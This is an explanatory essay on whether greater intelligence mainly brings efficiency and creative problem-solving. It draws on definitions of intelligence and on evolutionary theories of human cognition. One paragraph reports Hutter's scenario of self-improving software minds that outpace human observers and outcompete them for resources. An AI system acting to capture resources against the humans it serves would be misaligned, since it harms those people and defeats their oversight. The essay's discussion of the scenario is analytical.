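# Does greater intelligence mainly bring efficiency and creative problem-solving, and would the same hold for superhuman AI?

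## What the claim means and how intelligence is defined

Psychologists mostly use the word "intelligence" for reasoning, learning and coping with unfamiliar problems. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) more often mean success at reaching goals, however it is achieved. The two-benefit claim is a common view of what an agent (a person, an animal, a machine or anything else that acts towards goals) gains from greater intelligence. It holds that the main gains are efficiency, meaning that the agent gets the same things done with fewer resources, and creative problem-solving, meaning that it finds solutions it did not have before.

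The claim combines three statements that can be true or false independently. The first and weakest is that intelligence brings efficiency and creative problem-solving. A few good examples establish this, and hardly anyone would dispute it. The second, much stronger statement is that these two benefits outweigh everything else intelligence brings, which is what "mainly" means here. Establishing this requires a list of the other benefits and some way of comparing their sizes, not just examples, and the ranking might differ for a crow, a schoolteacher and a bank. The third is that the same pattern would hold for superhuman AI, meaning an artificial system far more capable than the best humans across most mental tasks. This forecast extrapolates from agents that people can study to agents that they cannot, and it holds only if whatever produces the pattern in people and present-day software keeps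 working above the human level.

### The two benefits and their rivals

Efficiency means reaching the same result with less time, energy, data or trial and error. Creative problem-solving means reaching a goal by a method the agent did not already know. The method only has to be new to the agent, so a child who works out that she can reach a shelf by stacking boxes has solved a problem creatively, even if other children have done it before.

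At least four other benefits of intelligence are also candidates for the main one. Judgement is choosing better among known options, for instance by predicting more accurately. Social benefit is a gain from understanding, cooperating with, persuading or outmanoeuvring other minds. Social learning is acquiring skills and knowledge from others instead of working them out alone. Power is control over resources and over what other people or systems do.

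Finding a shorter delivery route is a gain in efficiency. A courier with ten stops and no need to return to the depot can visit them in 3,628,800 different orders. If she finds a shorter one than yesterday's, she delivers the same parcels over fewer kilometres. She already knew how to drive any of those orders, so her only gain is the distance saved. People are very good at this sort of task, within limits. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, cites experiments in which people found near-optimal short routes through a small number of points on a flat map, apparently by eye. When the goal was the longest route instead, they did worse than a crude rule of thumb that always picks the farthest remaining point as the next stop.

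Suppose a woman locked out of her house discovers that she can turn the lock with a bent hairpin. This is creative problem-solving, because the only options she had before were to wait or to break a window. By her twentieth lock, she already knows the trick, and further practice only makes her quicker. Each creative gain therefore happens only once per agent, after which the method is one of the agent's known options.

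In a negotiation, greater intelligence can bring a social benefit rather than efficiency or a creative solution. Suppose two business partners are splitting up, both want the better shop, and they consider only three ways of dividing the assets. One partner senses that the other dreads going to court, so she holds out and gets the shop. She spent as many hours as he did and invented no new proposal, so her gain is social, with a little power too because she now controls the shop. If she had thought of a fourth division that suited both of them better, part of the gain would have been creative.

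A recipe learned from elders is the hardest case to classify. If the learner could have found it alone after a month of spoiled batches, the elders saved him trial and error, which is efficiency. But if the recipe grew out of generations of lucky accidents, he could not have reached the same result alone, so the benefit isn't that he reached it with less effort. He gained a new option that he did not discover himself. Cases like this are why social learning should be listed separately. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, uses the word "proxies" for supports that are not part of a system at its start, and argues that a general theory of intelligence must include society, technology and collectives among them.

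Judging bets well is the clearest example of a benefit of intelligence other than efficiency and creative problem-solving. *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), describes a game in which a player guesses whether two tossed 50-cent coins will show no heads, one or two. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses "one" averages 50 cents a round, against about 33 cents for someone who guesses at random. If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head 32%. A player who notices the bias and switches to "two" then earns twice as much on average as a player who sticks to "one", even though both play the same number of rounds at the same speed and choose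 from the same three guesses.

### How the claim could become trivial

Legg and Hutter remark that, with a little imagination, one can express seemingly any game, challenge, problem or test in the framework behind their coin game. That breadth is useful in a general theory, but it could make the two-benefit claim untestable. If a "problem" is any unmet goal, then getting the shop and winning the bet were both problems, and every success of an intelligent agent counts as problem-solving, so the claim would hold in any possible world. Requiring the means to be new to the agent prevents this. For example, "two heads" was on the list of guesses before the game began, so it was not new.

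Efficiency can also be defined broadly enough to include the other proposed benefits of intelligence. The player who spots the biased coins collects about $32 in 50 rounds, while the stubborn player needs about 100 rounds to collect the same sum, so spotting the bias can be described as saving 50 rounds. Any better result from the same resources can be restated as the same result from fewer resources, as long as the weaker agent could reach it by continuing for longer. Often it cannot, because the game may stop after 50 rounds, a surgeon choosing between two operations gets one choice, and the business partner had one afternoon. A fair comparison therefore uses the situations that the agents actually face. The gain is efficiency if the agents reach the same result with different resources, but it has some other source if their results differ even with the same resources.

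This gives a test for whether a benefit falls outside the two-benefit claim. Suppose the more intelligent agent spends as much time, energy, data and trial and error as its less intelligent rival, and both choose from the same list of options. If the more intelligent agent still comes out ahead, the benefit is neither efficiency nor creative problem-solving. The gains from the negotiation and the bet pass this test, and so does the gain from the recipe if no one person could have reinvented it, so the two benefits are not the only ones. These examples don't show whether they are the main ones, since anybody can pick five examples that lean one way.

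The test classifies payoffs, regardless of the mechanisms that produce them. A chess player who can look three moves further ahead in the same ten minutes picks a better move from a list of legal moves that both players know, so her gain counts as judgement, even though quicker thinking produced it. Real gains are also mixed. For example, a doctor who diagnoses more accurately will also order fewer tests. Hochberg treats efficient, accurate and complete attainment of a goal as separate, of which only efficiency is a saving, but a study that records only the final outcome cannot distinguish them.

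### Legg and Hutter's formula

Many definitions of intelligence include one of the benefits attributed to it. Among those that Legg and Hutter collected, the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, put judgement at the centre, and the psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, quotes two more definitions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, and the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defined it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in an immense search space. Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition nearly includes both efficiency and creative problem-solving. Someone who starts from Binet's definition will conclude that intelligence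 is mainly good for judgement, but that conclusion follows from the definition rather than from evidence about the world.

Legg and Hutter tried to extract what such definitions share: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

Here π is the agent, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and gives its next action (or the odds of each possible action). The symbol μ stands for an environment, such as a game, a puzzle or the coin tosses, which sends the agent observations and a numerical reward that defines the goal. V(μ,π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's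 weight, which halves with each additional bit. The sign Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 5-bit description has weight 1/32, and one with a 15-bit description has weight 1/32,768. Earning half the available reward in the simple environment therefore adds 512 times as much to an agent's Υ as earning all of it in the complicated one. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

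The formula has no term for the resources an agent uses. Two machines that both reach V = 0.8 get the same Υ, even if one runs on a watch battery and the other needs a power station. Legg and Hutter left resources out deliberately, because they consider resource limits in a definition either superfluous, since every real agent faces them anyway, or wrong. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human would not strike anyone as more intelligent than the human merely because its brain is smaller. They would even call a machine intelligent if it worked from an absurdly large table of precomputed answers, however wasteful it was, as long as it succeeded across a huge range of environments.

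Learning from less data does raise Υ indirectly in many environments, because total reward is capped and a slow learner never recovers the reward it misses. In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, the agent earns a reward whenever it switches between two buttons, and the available reward halves each round. An agent that misses the first three rewards has lost seven-eighths of the total it could have earned. Using less energy or computing power raises Υ only in environments that happen to reward it.

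Υ counts a gain from judgement as much as an equal gain from a new invention, so it favours neither. But it gives less weight to environments that take longer programs to describe. An environment that contains a shrewd human negotiator would presumably take a very long program, so skill with other minds would add almost nothing to the score compared with skill at alternating buttons. It is doubtful that the weights deserve that much trust. They rest on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the verbal definition as one more account of performance in decision making, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motive for the mathematical one. No computer can calculate K exactly, so Υ can be used to reason about agents but not to rank real ones.

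### Definitions that divide by cost

Chollet observes that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by writing in knowledge about it or by giving the system unlimited practice. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably. For Chollet, a high score reached this way shows the engineers' intelligence. He defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks, taking account of its priors (what it knew at the outset), its experience (how much practice it had) and how far the tasks demand generalisation beyond that practice. If two systems have similar priors and equal practice on tasks that nobody prepared them for, the more intelligent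 one ends up with more skill. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this idea as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

The gigantic table of answers would be extremely intelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition, but it would have next to no intelligence by Chollet's, because it learns nothing and its makers supplied everything in advance.

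Chollet's definition makes "intelligence brings efficiency" nearly a tautology, but only for efficiency in using data and prior knowledge. A learner that needs only three examples but uses a great deal of electricity on each can still rate highly. The definition also gives some support to the claim about creative problem-solving, since a system that learns an unfamiliar skill adds to the options it knows. It leaves out how much an agent gains from skills it already has. In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Joseph Chen notes that schools call fast learners gifted, rather than people who have memorized many facts. That is a fair report of how people talk, but patients and clients often want to hire someone who already knows a lot.

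Chollet wanted a definition that AI researchers could build tests on, and he does not claim that his is the only correct one. He built one such test himself, the ARC puzzles, which are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares rival definitions of artificial general intelligence and finds that performance-based definitions risk being so loose that existing systems pass easily, while Chollet's risks being so narrow that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

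Yudkowsky reached a similar division in a different way. His essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from an agent's preferences over all possible outcomes. He counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. The smaller this fraction, the greater the agent's optimisation power. Taking the logarithm to base 2 and dropping the minus sign gives the power in bits. An outcome as good as the best 1 in 1,024 is worth 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. The courier who finds the single best of her 3,628,800 routes scores almost 22. This number does not depend on the resources used in the search. In an essay published the next day, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky therefore distinguished optimisation power from intelligence, which he defined as that power divided by the resources used, or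 else by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into making the system.

Dividing bits by resources gives awkward results. An agent that reaches 10 bits with 5 units of resources scores 2 bits per unit. Another that reaches 1 bit with a tenth of a unit scores 10 and looks five times as intelligent, although it has done almost nothing. Dividing by time also works poorly. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's (2012) repost of the first essay, pointed out that a rate in bits per second rises in proportion to clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster will not make it intelligent. The number of bits also depends on the starting point. The review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action, and a different default gives a different number of bits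 for the same achievement.

The division may be unnecessary. In a discussion under *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that Yudkowsky's undivided measure already accounts for resources such as computing cycles and memory, because an agent that wastes resources it needs tends to end up with a worse outcome. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* went further, arguing that something is a resource only if the agent could have spent it on another goal. On this view, frugality matters for intermediate goals but makes no sense as a way of rating how well an agent pursues everything it ultimately wants. This matters for the two-benefit claim because the benefit of efficiency depends on how the agent uses what it saves. The courier gains nothing from finishing an hour early if she does nothing with the hour.

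Chen, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, argues that a definition of an inexact everyday notion can't be correct, only more or less satisfactory for a purpose. To compare humans with AI, Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. This definition makes judgement central to intelligence, just as Chollet's makes efficiency central. For comparing the benefits of intelligence, the most satisfactory definition is one that doesn't decide in advance which benefit is the main one. Legg and Hutter's verbal definition comes closest, if we leave out its mathematical weights and record the resources used separately.

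### The general factor

Research on people seldom uses any of these definitions. It uses test scores and the general factor, or g, that underlies them. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The general factor is a statistical measure of how far a person's scores on different tests rise and fall together. Legg and Hutter describe a widely held view among psychologists that g sits at the top of a hierarchy, with more specialised abilities below it.

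Chollet compares g to physical fitness. If many people were tested at sprinting, swimming and sit-ups, their results would correlate, so a general factor of physical ability would emerge. That factor would be useful for comparing people, but it would not show that a fit person can cope with any physical task, such as living on the ocean floor. Intelligence tests likewise contain only tasks that humans can do. They are an even worse guide to general ability in machines. Legg and Hutter note that a collection of special-purpose programs could earn a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else, and some critics doubt that a single scale suits very different kinds of minds.

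For the two-benefit claim, g has a more immediate weakness. It describes how scores vary together but doesn't explain how higher scorers benefit. If people with higher scores earn more, it could be because they work faster, have more original ideas, make fewer bad decisions or get on better with the boss, and the correlation would look the same in each case. Such findings can show that intelligence brings a benefit, and roughly how large it is, but not which one.

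### Who gets the benefit

The gains from intelligence may go to the intelligent being itself, to the group it belongs to, or to those who use it, and the balance between benefits can shift with the recipient. IBM benefited when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but Deep Blue did not. The business partner who won the shop gained exactly what her counterpart lost, so her insight produced no net gain for the two of them together, whereas the elders' recipe feeds a whole village.

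The essay *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* bases part of its argument on this distinction. Citing the economist Garett Jones, it reports that IQ correlates only modestly with income among individuals, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with national outcomes. It attributes the difference to spillovers, meaning that clever people make those around them better off. If that is right, looking only at individuals would miss much of the benefit. But richer countries also feed and school their children better, which may raise test scores, so the national correlation does not show which causes which. The essay also argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust that make many people cooperate. A president can command a great deal without outthinking everyone, because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate.

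The user or owner of an AI is usually the one who benefits from it, but that is not guaranteed to continue. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of software minds that grow ever faster and more capable. He calls the minds insiders and the ordinary humans watching them outsiders. If the society turns a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, the outsiders soon cannot follow what is happening inside. If it keeps taking in more matter, the outsiders compete with it for resources and lose. In either scenario, efficiency and invention might both grow enormously, with the gains going to the insiders.

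## Evolutionary theories of what intelligence is for

Evolution favors a trait only if it helps an animal or its relatives leave more surviving offspring. By that standard, human intelligence has large disadvantages. According to *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015), the brain makes up about 2% of a modern human's weight but uses about 20% of the energy. Large heads also make birth harder, and slow-growing children need extra years of care. Researchers agree that some benefit outweighed these disadvantages but disagree about which one.

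Evolutionary theories of intelligence try to explain why it evolved, so they are only indirect evidence about what it is mainly good for today. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm long before they helped any bird to fly, and intelligence may likewise have evolved for one benefit and now bring mostly others. But each theory describes a way thinking can be useful, and most of those ways still apply.

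### A world that varies

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith set out the most general theory in *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). He proposes that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with the complexity of its environment. He uses "complexity" to mean variety, so an environment is complex for an animal if it can be in many different states. Cognition benefits the animal when those states call for different behaviour.

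Flexible behaviour is worth having only where conditions vary in a way that matters and the animal can tell fairly reliably which condition it is in. Suppose beetles hide under leaves on 60% of days and sit in open grass on the rest. A bird that always searches the leaves eats on 60% of days. A bird that uses the weather to guess where the beetles are, and is right 80% of the time, eats on 80% of days. But if it is right only 55% of the time, it eats less often than the first bird, even before counting the extra energy its larger brain uses. Larger-brained birds and mammals tend to survive better in unfamiliar places, as the theory predicts.

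The clever bird benefits from good judgement, as does the player who spots the biased coins. The most general theory therefore starts from a benefit left out of the claim that intelligence mainly brings efficiency and creative problem-solving.

Critics object that the theory is too broad to be informative, since almost any difficulty an animal meets can count as complexity. Its defenders can reply that it rules out resource-intensive thinking where conditions never change or change without warning, and that it competes with views that explain minds by the internal organisation of living things rather than by their surroundings.

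Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, describe cognition as a way of resolving uncertainty, and point out that living in a group both adds uncertainty and removes it. A companion may steal food at any moment, but a group also spots a hawk sooner than a lone animal would. Group life therefore does not necessarily require more thinking overall.

### Testing actions in the head

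In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett ranked creatures by how they test their actions. Darwinian creatures, the lowest, have fixed behaviour, and those whose behaviour is ill-suited die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. Popperian creatures test actions in an inner model of the world before risking them in the real one. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who remarked that this lets our hypotheses die in our place. Gregorian creatures, the highest, are named after the psychologist Richard Gregory and also think with tools they get from others, such as words, numbers and maps.

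Testing actions mentally brings both efficiency and creative problem-solving. Suppose an ape can get fruit out of a box only by making three moves in the right order, with four possible moves at each step. Trying all 64 sequences at ten minutes each would take almost 11 hours, whereas an ape that can picture the results might need a few minutes. The gain here is in efficiency, because physical trial and error would also have succeeded eventually.

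With ten moves instead of three, there are over a million sequences. An ape that learns only from rewards will never get the fruit, because the first nine moves give it no sign of progress. Nor can it learn by trial and error whether a rotten log will hold over a ravine, because the first mistake kills it. In these cases, an ape with a good inner model has an option that the other ape would never have had. The mental process is the same as before, but it makes the ape more efficient if blind trial could have reached the same result within a lifetime, and lets it do something new if not.

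Testing an action in an inner model helps only as far as the model is accurate. Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, recounts how the researcher Geza Teleki tried to fish termites out of their nests with a probe, as chimpanzees do. Teleki concluded that nobody could work out in advance which probe would do best, where to insert it or how to twist it. He had to learn by trial and error or, better, by copying an experienced chimpanzee named Leakey. A defender of Dennett could answer that a rough model is still useful if it rules out enough hopeless options, and Teleki presumably ruled out many unsuitable tools without trying them. But copying Leakey is different from testing options in an inner model, and several of the theories below depend on how much of human success came from each.

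### The cognitive niche

The theory closest to the two-benefit claim came from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore in 1987, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later expanded it. Pinker (2010) explains in *The cognitive niche* that almost everything animals eat, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that has evolved defences against being eaten. Animals run, hide or grow armour, and plants make their leaves poisonous. An ordinary predator overcomes these defences by evolving better weapons, which takes many generations and gives the prey time to evolve too. People can invent a trap, or a way to wash out a poison, within one lifetime. The prey can still respond only by evolving, so it falls further behind. Tooby and DeVore called this opportunity the cognitive niche.

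Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides later described the ability behind it as improvisational intelligence. On their account, other animals have only dedicated intelligence, meaning mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular recurring problems, such as choosing a mate. Humans can also reason about cause and effect well enough to improvise solutions to problems their ancestors never met, which is almost by definition creative problem-solving.

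Pinker illustrates how such reasoning helps foragers by retelling the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognise an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at the entrance. They smoke it out with slow-burning crust from old termite nests, watch for smoke to find the other exits, and seal them. Then they listen at the ground and dig. On one hunt, after several holes had turned up nothing, a man tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others heard the knot knocking underground, dug there and reached the armadillo on the first try.

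The vine saved the hunters a lot of digging, and it was also a creative solution if the man thought of it that day. But Pinker notes that earlier generations had passed down part of the reasoning behind the hunt, and several men had to work together. The hunt therefore involved at least four of the benefits on the list.

Pinker argues that know-how, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable, so he does not put efficiency and invention first either. A person can teach someone else to fish without losing the skill, as she would lose a fish she gave away. Language makes such lessons easy to give, and favours that take little effort but help others a great deal are a good basis for cooperation. Whiten and Erdal, in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, go further and call the explanation based on intelligence and technology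 "compelling, yet insufficient". They think cooperation, egalitarian groups, the ability to infer what others are thinking, and culture are also needed to explain how a medium-sized ape came to compete with lions for large prey.

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, raised an objection to any theory of this kind. Foragers can learn mathematics and law, although neither would have helped their ancestors survive, so Wallace concluded that a higher intelligence must have guided human evolution. Pinker answers that people apply old abilities to new subjects through metaphor. English speakers say a meeting "went from" three to four o'clock as though it had moved through space, and people use the logic of position to reason about time, ownership and scientific variables. He adds that the new subjects don't come easily to anyone, as one would expect if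 people are using abilities that evolved for something else.

### Companions as the harder problem

Humphrey, also a psychologist, doubts that practical life demands much invention. He argues against a view he admits he once held, that creative intellect evolved to solve practical problems, as if our ancestors had lived like Robinson Crusoe alone on his island. He accepts that new techniques help an animal survive, but he thinks subsistence mostly requires knowledge rather than imagination, and that animals pick up this knowledge by luck, practice or copying. In northern Zaire, for example, people beat termite mounds with sticks to imitate the sound of falling rain, which brings the termites to the surface. Somebody may once have reasoned that this would work, but Humphrey thinks it was more likely discovered by accident, and later termite hunters only had to learn the trick. He also spent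 two months watching mountain gorillas, which do well on intelligence tests, and saw them do little except eat, sleep and play.

Other members of the group are a harder problem because they react. If an animal has three options and its rival has three possible responses to each, looking two exchanges ahead means considering 81 sequences of events, and the rival may change its aims in the meantime. Accumulated knowledge cannot settle such a contest, just as it cannot settle a game of chess. Humphrey also argues that an animal that outwits its companions leaves more offspring, who inherit its intelligence, so the next generation faces cleverer companions. He called this a ratchet and thought it would stop only when social disputes took up too much time.

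The benefit in this account is social, but Humphrey thought that animals had to make up the time they spent socialising. An animal that spends all morning on its companions must be at least twice as productive in the afternoon. Group life makes this possible because it works like a school, where the young can experiment in safety and copy experienced elders. Social intelligence helps individuals outmanoeuvre each other, but it also benefits the whole group by holding it together, so that its members can keep learning better subsistence techniques.

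Humphrey wrote that he had yet to hear of a chimpanzee or a human forager using full powers of inference on a practical problem of survival. The knotted vine looks like a counterexample, although Chagnon's account does not make clear whether the man had seen someone else do it before. Humphrey also raised a problem for the idea that social complexity drives intelligence. Wolves have complex societies without, it seems, matching intelligence, while orang-utans are intelligent without complex societies. He replied that there were no agreed measures of social complexity or intelligence, and asked for a laboratory test in which the animal deals with a partner that keeps adapting to it.

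### Group size, diet and the primate brain

In the 1990s the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared primate species and found that those living in larger groups have a relatively larger neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. His explanation, the social brain hypothesis, is that animals in larger groups have more relationships to keep track of. A group of 5 contains 10 pairs, while a group of 50 contains 1,225. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* favors this hypothesis because neocortex size does not seem to vary with several measures of diet and habitat.

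Later research weakened this case. In 2017 Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham published *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, a comparison of more than 140 primate species. Fruit eaters had larger brains than leaf eaters of the same body size, and once the researchers accounted for diet, group size no longer helped predict brain size. They measured whole brains rather than the neocortex, which may explain part of the disagreement.

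Neither correlation shows why large brains evolved. Large groups may favour large brains, or large brains may make large groups possible. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so finding it may take memory and planning. But fruit also contains far more usable energy than leaves, so eating it may provide the energy for a larger brain that is useful for something else.

Dunbar and Susanne Shultz have replied that primates form groups to solve ecological problems, above all avoiding predators, so a social explanation and an ecological one can both be true. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, also call the debate "somewhat misbegotten", because people get their food by social means. This is a fair point about humans, who hunt in teams and share the meat. But it also makes the social brain hypothesis weaker evidence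 that outwitting companions is the main benefit of intelligence, since much social skill would then serve to get food.

### The cultural niche

Richerson and Boyd take an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the tropics live on, contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible, but cyanide does serious harm over the years even in amounts too small to taste. A cook who notices that the bitterness has gone halfway through the procedure might sensibly but wrongly conclude that she can skip the remaining steps. She would save hours of work every day, and nobody in her family would fall ill for a long time. A neighbour who follows her grandmother's whole procedure would protect her family better, even without knowing why it works.

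Cases like this are the basis of the cultural niche theory, the main rival to the cognitive niche theory. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are cleverer than chimpanzees but argue that no one is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. They think people survive by relying on skills that built up over many generations.

Stranded explorers provide a sort of natural experiment. In 1845 Sir John Franklin led two British ships into the Canadian Arctic with a large library and three years of food, and ice trapped them at King William Island. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, although Inuit have raised children in the region for at least 700 years, according to Boyd's *Culture*. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the local Netsilik people to teach him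 to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and his crew survived.

The comparison is imperfect because Franklin's men were sick, possibly from lead in their tinned food, and far outnumbered an Inuit hunting camp. They might not have found enough food on the island even if they had known how to hunt there.

A better case is the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland, who were healthy adults in their own country. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older people, whose possessions were buried with them, as custom required. The community lost its kayaks, bows and three-pronged fishing spears. People remembered the tools, but for about 40 years nobody managed to remake them, even though the population was shrinking and the streams were full of fish. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their numbers grew.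 Lack of need cannot explain the gap, and lack of materials probably can't either, since they could make the tools as soon as someone showed them how.

Defenders of the cognitive niche answer that social learning spreads the work of invention, because one clever person works something out and everybody else learns it with little effort. On that view, social learning is a form of efficiency, and the claim that intelligence mainly brings efficiency and creative problem-solving still holds. Boyd and colleagues use evolutionary models to argue that this account must be incomplete. In made-up numbers, suppose that knowing the right way to hunt brings in 10 units of food and that working it out uses up 3, so everyone who works it out gains 7. The first person to copy gains the full 10, so copying spreads. But the animals move and the ice changes, and as more people copy other copiers, more of them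 learn methods that no longer work. The average gain from copying falls until it reaches 7, which is what everybody gained before anyone copied, and copying stops spreading. If copying only saves effort, then in the long run it leaves the population no better off.

Copying raises the average only if it also improves the stock of methods. Boyd and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. People can rely on their own observations when these are clear and copy when they are not. They can start from a tool that others have already improved and add a small change. They can also copy whoever does best, even without understanding why. A hunter who copies the shape of the bow from the best bowyer in his village and the lashing from the best hunter in the next may end up with a better bow than anyone had before, even though nobody invented anything.

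The keel of the West Greenland kayak developed in much this way. In 1824 the hunter Jens Reimer wanted to fire a gun from his kayak without veering off course. He tried trailing a line behind it, which failed. He then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders of European ships, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him with even cruder plates, which they hid below the waterline out of embarrassment, and there the plates worked. Further small improvements over 50 years produced the modern keel. Reimer was trying to solve a problem creatively, but the decisive step, putting the plate underwater, was an accident.

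Experiments with puzzle boxes fit this account. When an adult opens a box using some obviously pointless steps, children copy all of them, while chimpanzees tend to skip them. The chimpanzees' approach is more efficient for opening the box, but the children's would work better for preparing manioc. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, add that opportunity matters as well as ability. They estimate that a male chimpanzee can watch about 20 different adult males use tools in his lifetime, compared with more than 300 for a hunter-gatherer, and they attribute chimpanzees' crude copying to their social hierarchies rather than to limited minds.

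The cultural niche still requires intelligence, since someone has to come up with the variants that others copy. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, report that some evolutionary psychologists go further, denying that accumulated culture explains much and crediting complex behaviour to evolved individual cognition instead. Richerson and Boyd accept part of the objection. They hold that individual learning matters most when an innovation is new and there is hardly anyone to copy, but that many people applying weak intelligence over many generations can produce better solutions than any single genius. That seems right for kayaks, which have many parts, and for manioc, where feedback is slow. It's less convincing for a trick like the knotted vine, which one person could invent and test in an afternoon.

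### Courtship and argument

Two further theories explain intelligence by its effect on other people. In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller compares human wit, music and storytelling to the peacock's tail. A brain uses a lot of energy and easily goes wrong, so an impressive performance shows a possible mate that the performer has good genes. This would explain why people put so much effort into things of little practical use. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* (2022) similarly argues that human intelligence goes far beyond what life on the savannah required.

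Pinker thinks that reasoning, cooperation and language are useful enough to explain intelligence without giving sexual selection a leading role. He also finds it odd that, if the brain is a courtship ornament, both sexes have it and it reaches full size by the age of ten. On the point about both sexes, Miller replies that men and women both choose their partners carefully. Richerson and Boyd describe a study that asked Ache hunters in Paraguay whether they would rather join a band in which they would stand out or one with other good hunters, where their families would get more meat. Single men mostly chose to stand out, while men with dependent children overwhelmingly chose the meat. The study concerned hunting rather than intelligence, but it suggests that showing off is one motive among several and is strongest before people have children.

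The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning, in the narrow sense of finding and weighing reasons, evolved for argument, both to persuade others and to avoid being talked into things. The best evidence is the pattern of errors people make when they reason. They readily find reasons for what they already believe and overlook reasons against it, which seriously hinders finding the truth but helps in winning an argument. They are more critical of other people's reasons, and groups that discuss a logic puzzle often solve it even when most of their members failed alone.

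An obvious objection is that people also reason well alone, for example when they follow an animal's tracks. Mercier and Sperber reply that most such inference is intuitive and that their theory does not cover it. This defends the theory by narrowing it, so the theory cannot show that intelligence as a whole is mainly for persuasion. But it suggests that part of the gain in judgement requires someone to disagree with.

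### A model of brain growth

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to go beyond correlations by calculating how large a brain should evolve under different conditions. Their model describes females whose bodies consist of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. At each age, a female divides her energy among these tissues. Part of the brain's share goes to learning and remembering skills, which she uses to obtain more energy from four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another female, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner entered published estimates of the energy needed to grow and maintain brain and body tissue, let the division of energy evolve, and searched for the mix of challenges that best reproduced modern humans.

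The model fit best with about 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals. With that mix, it predicted an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed 1.31.

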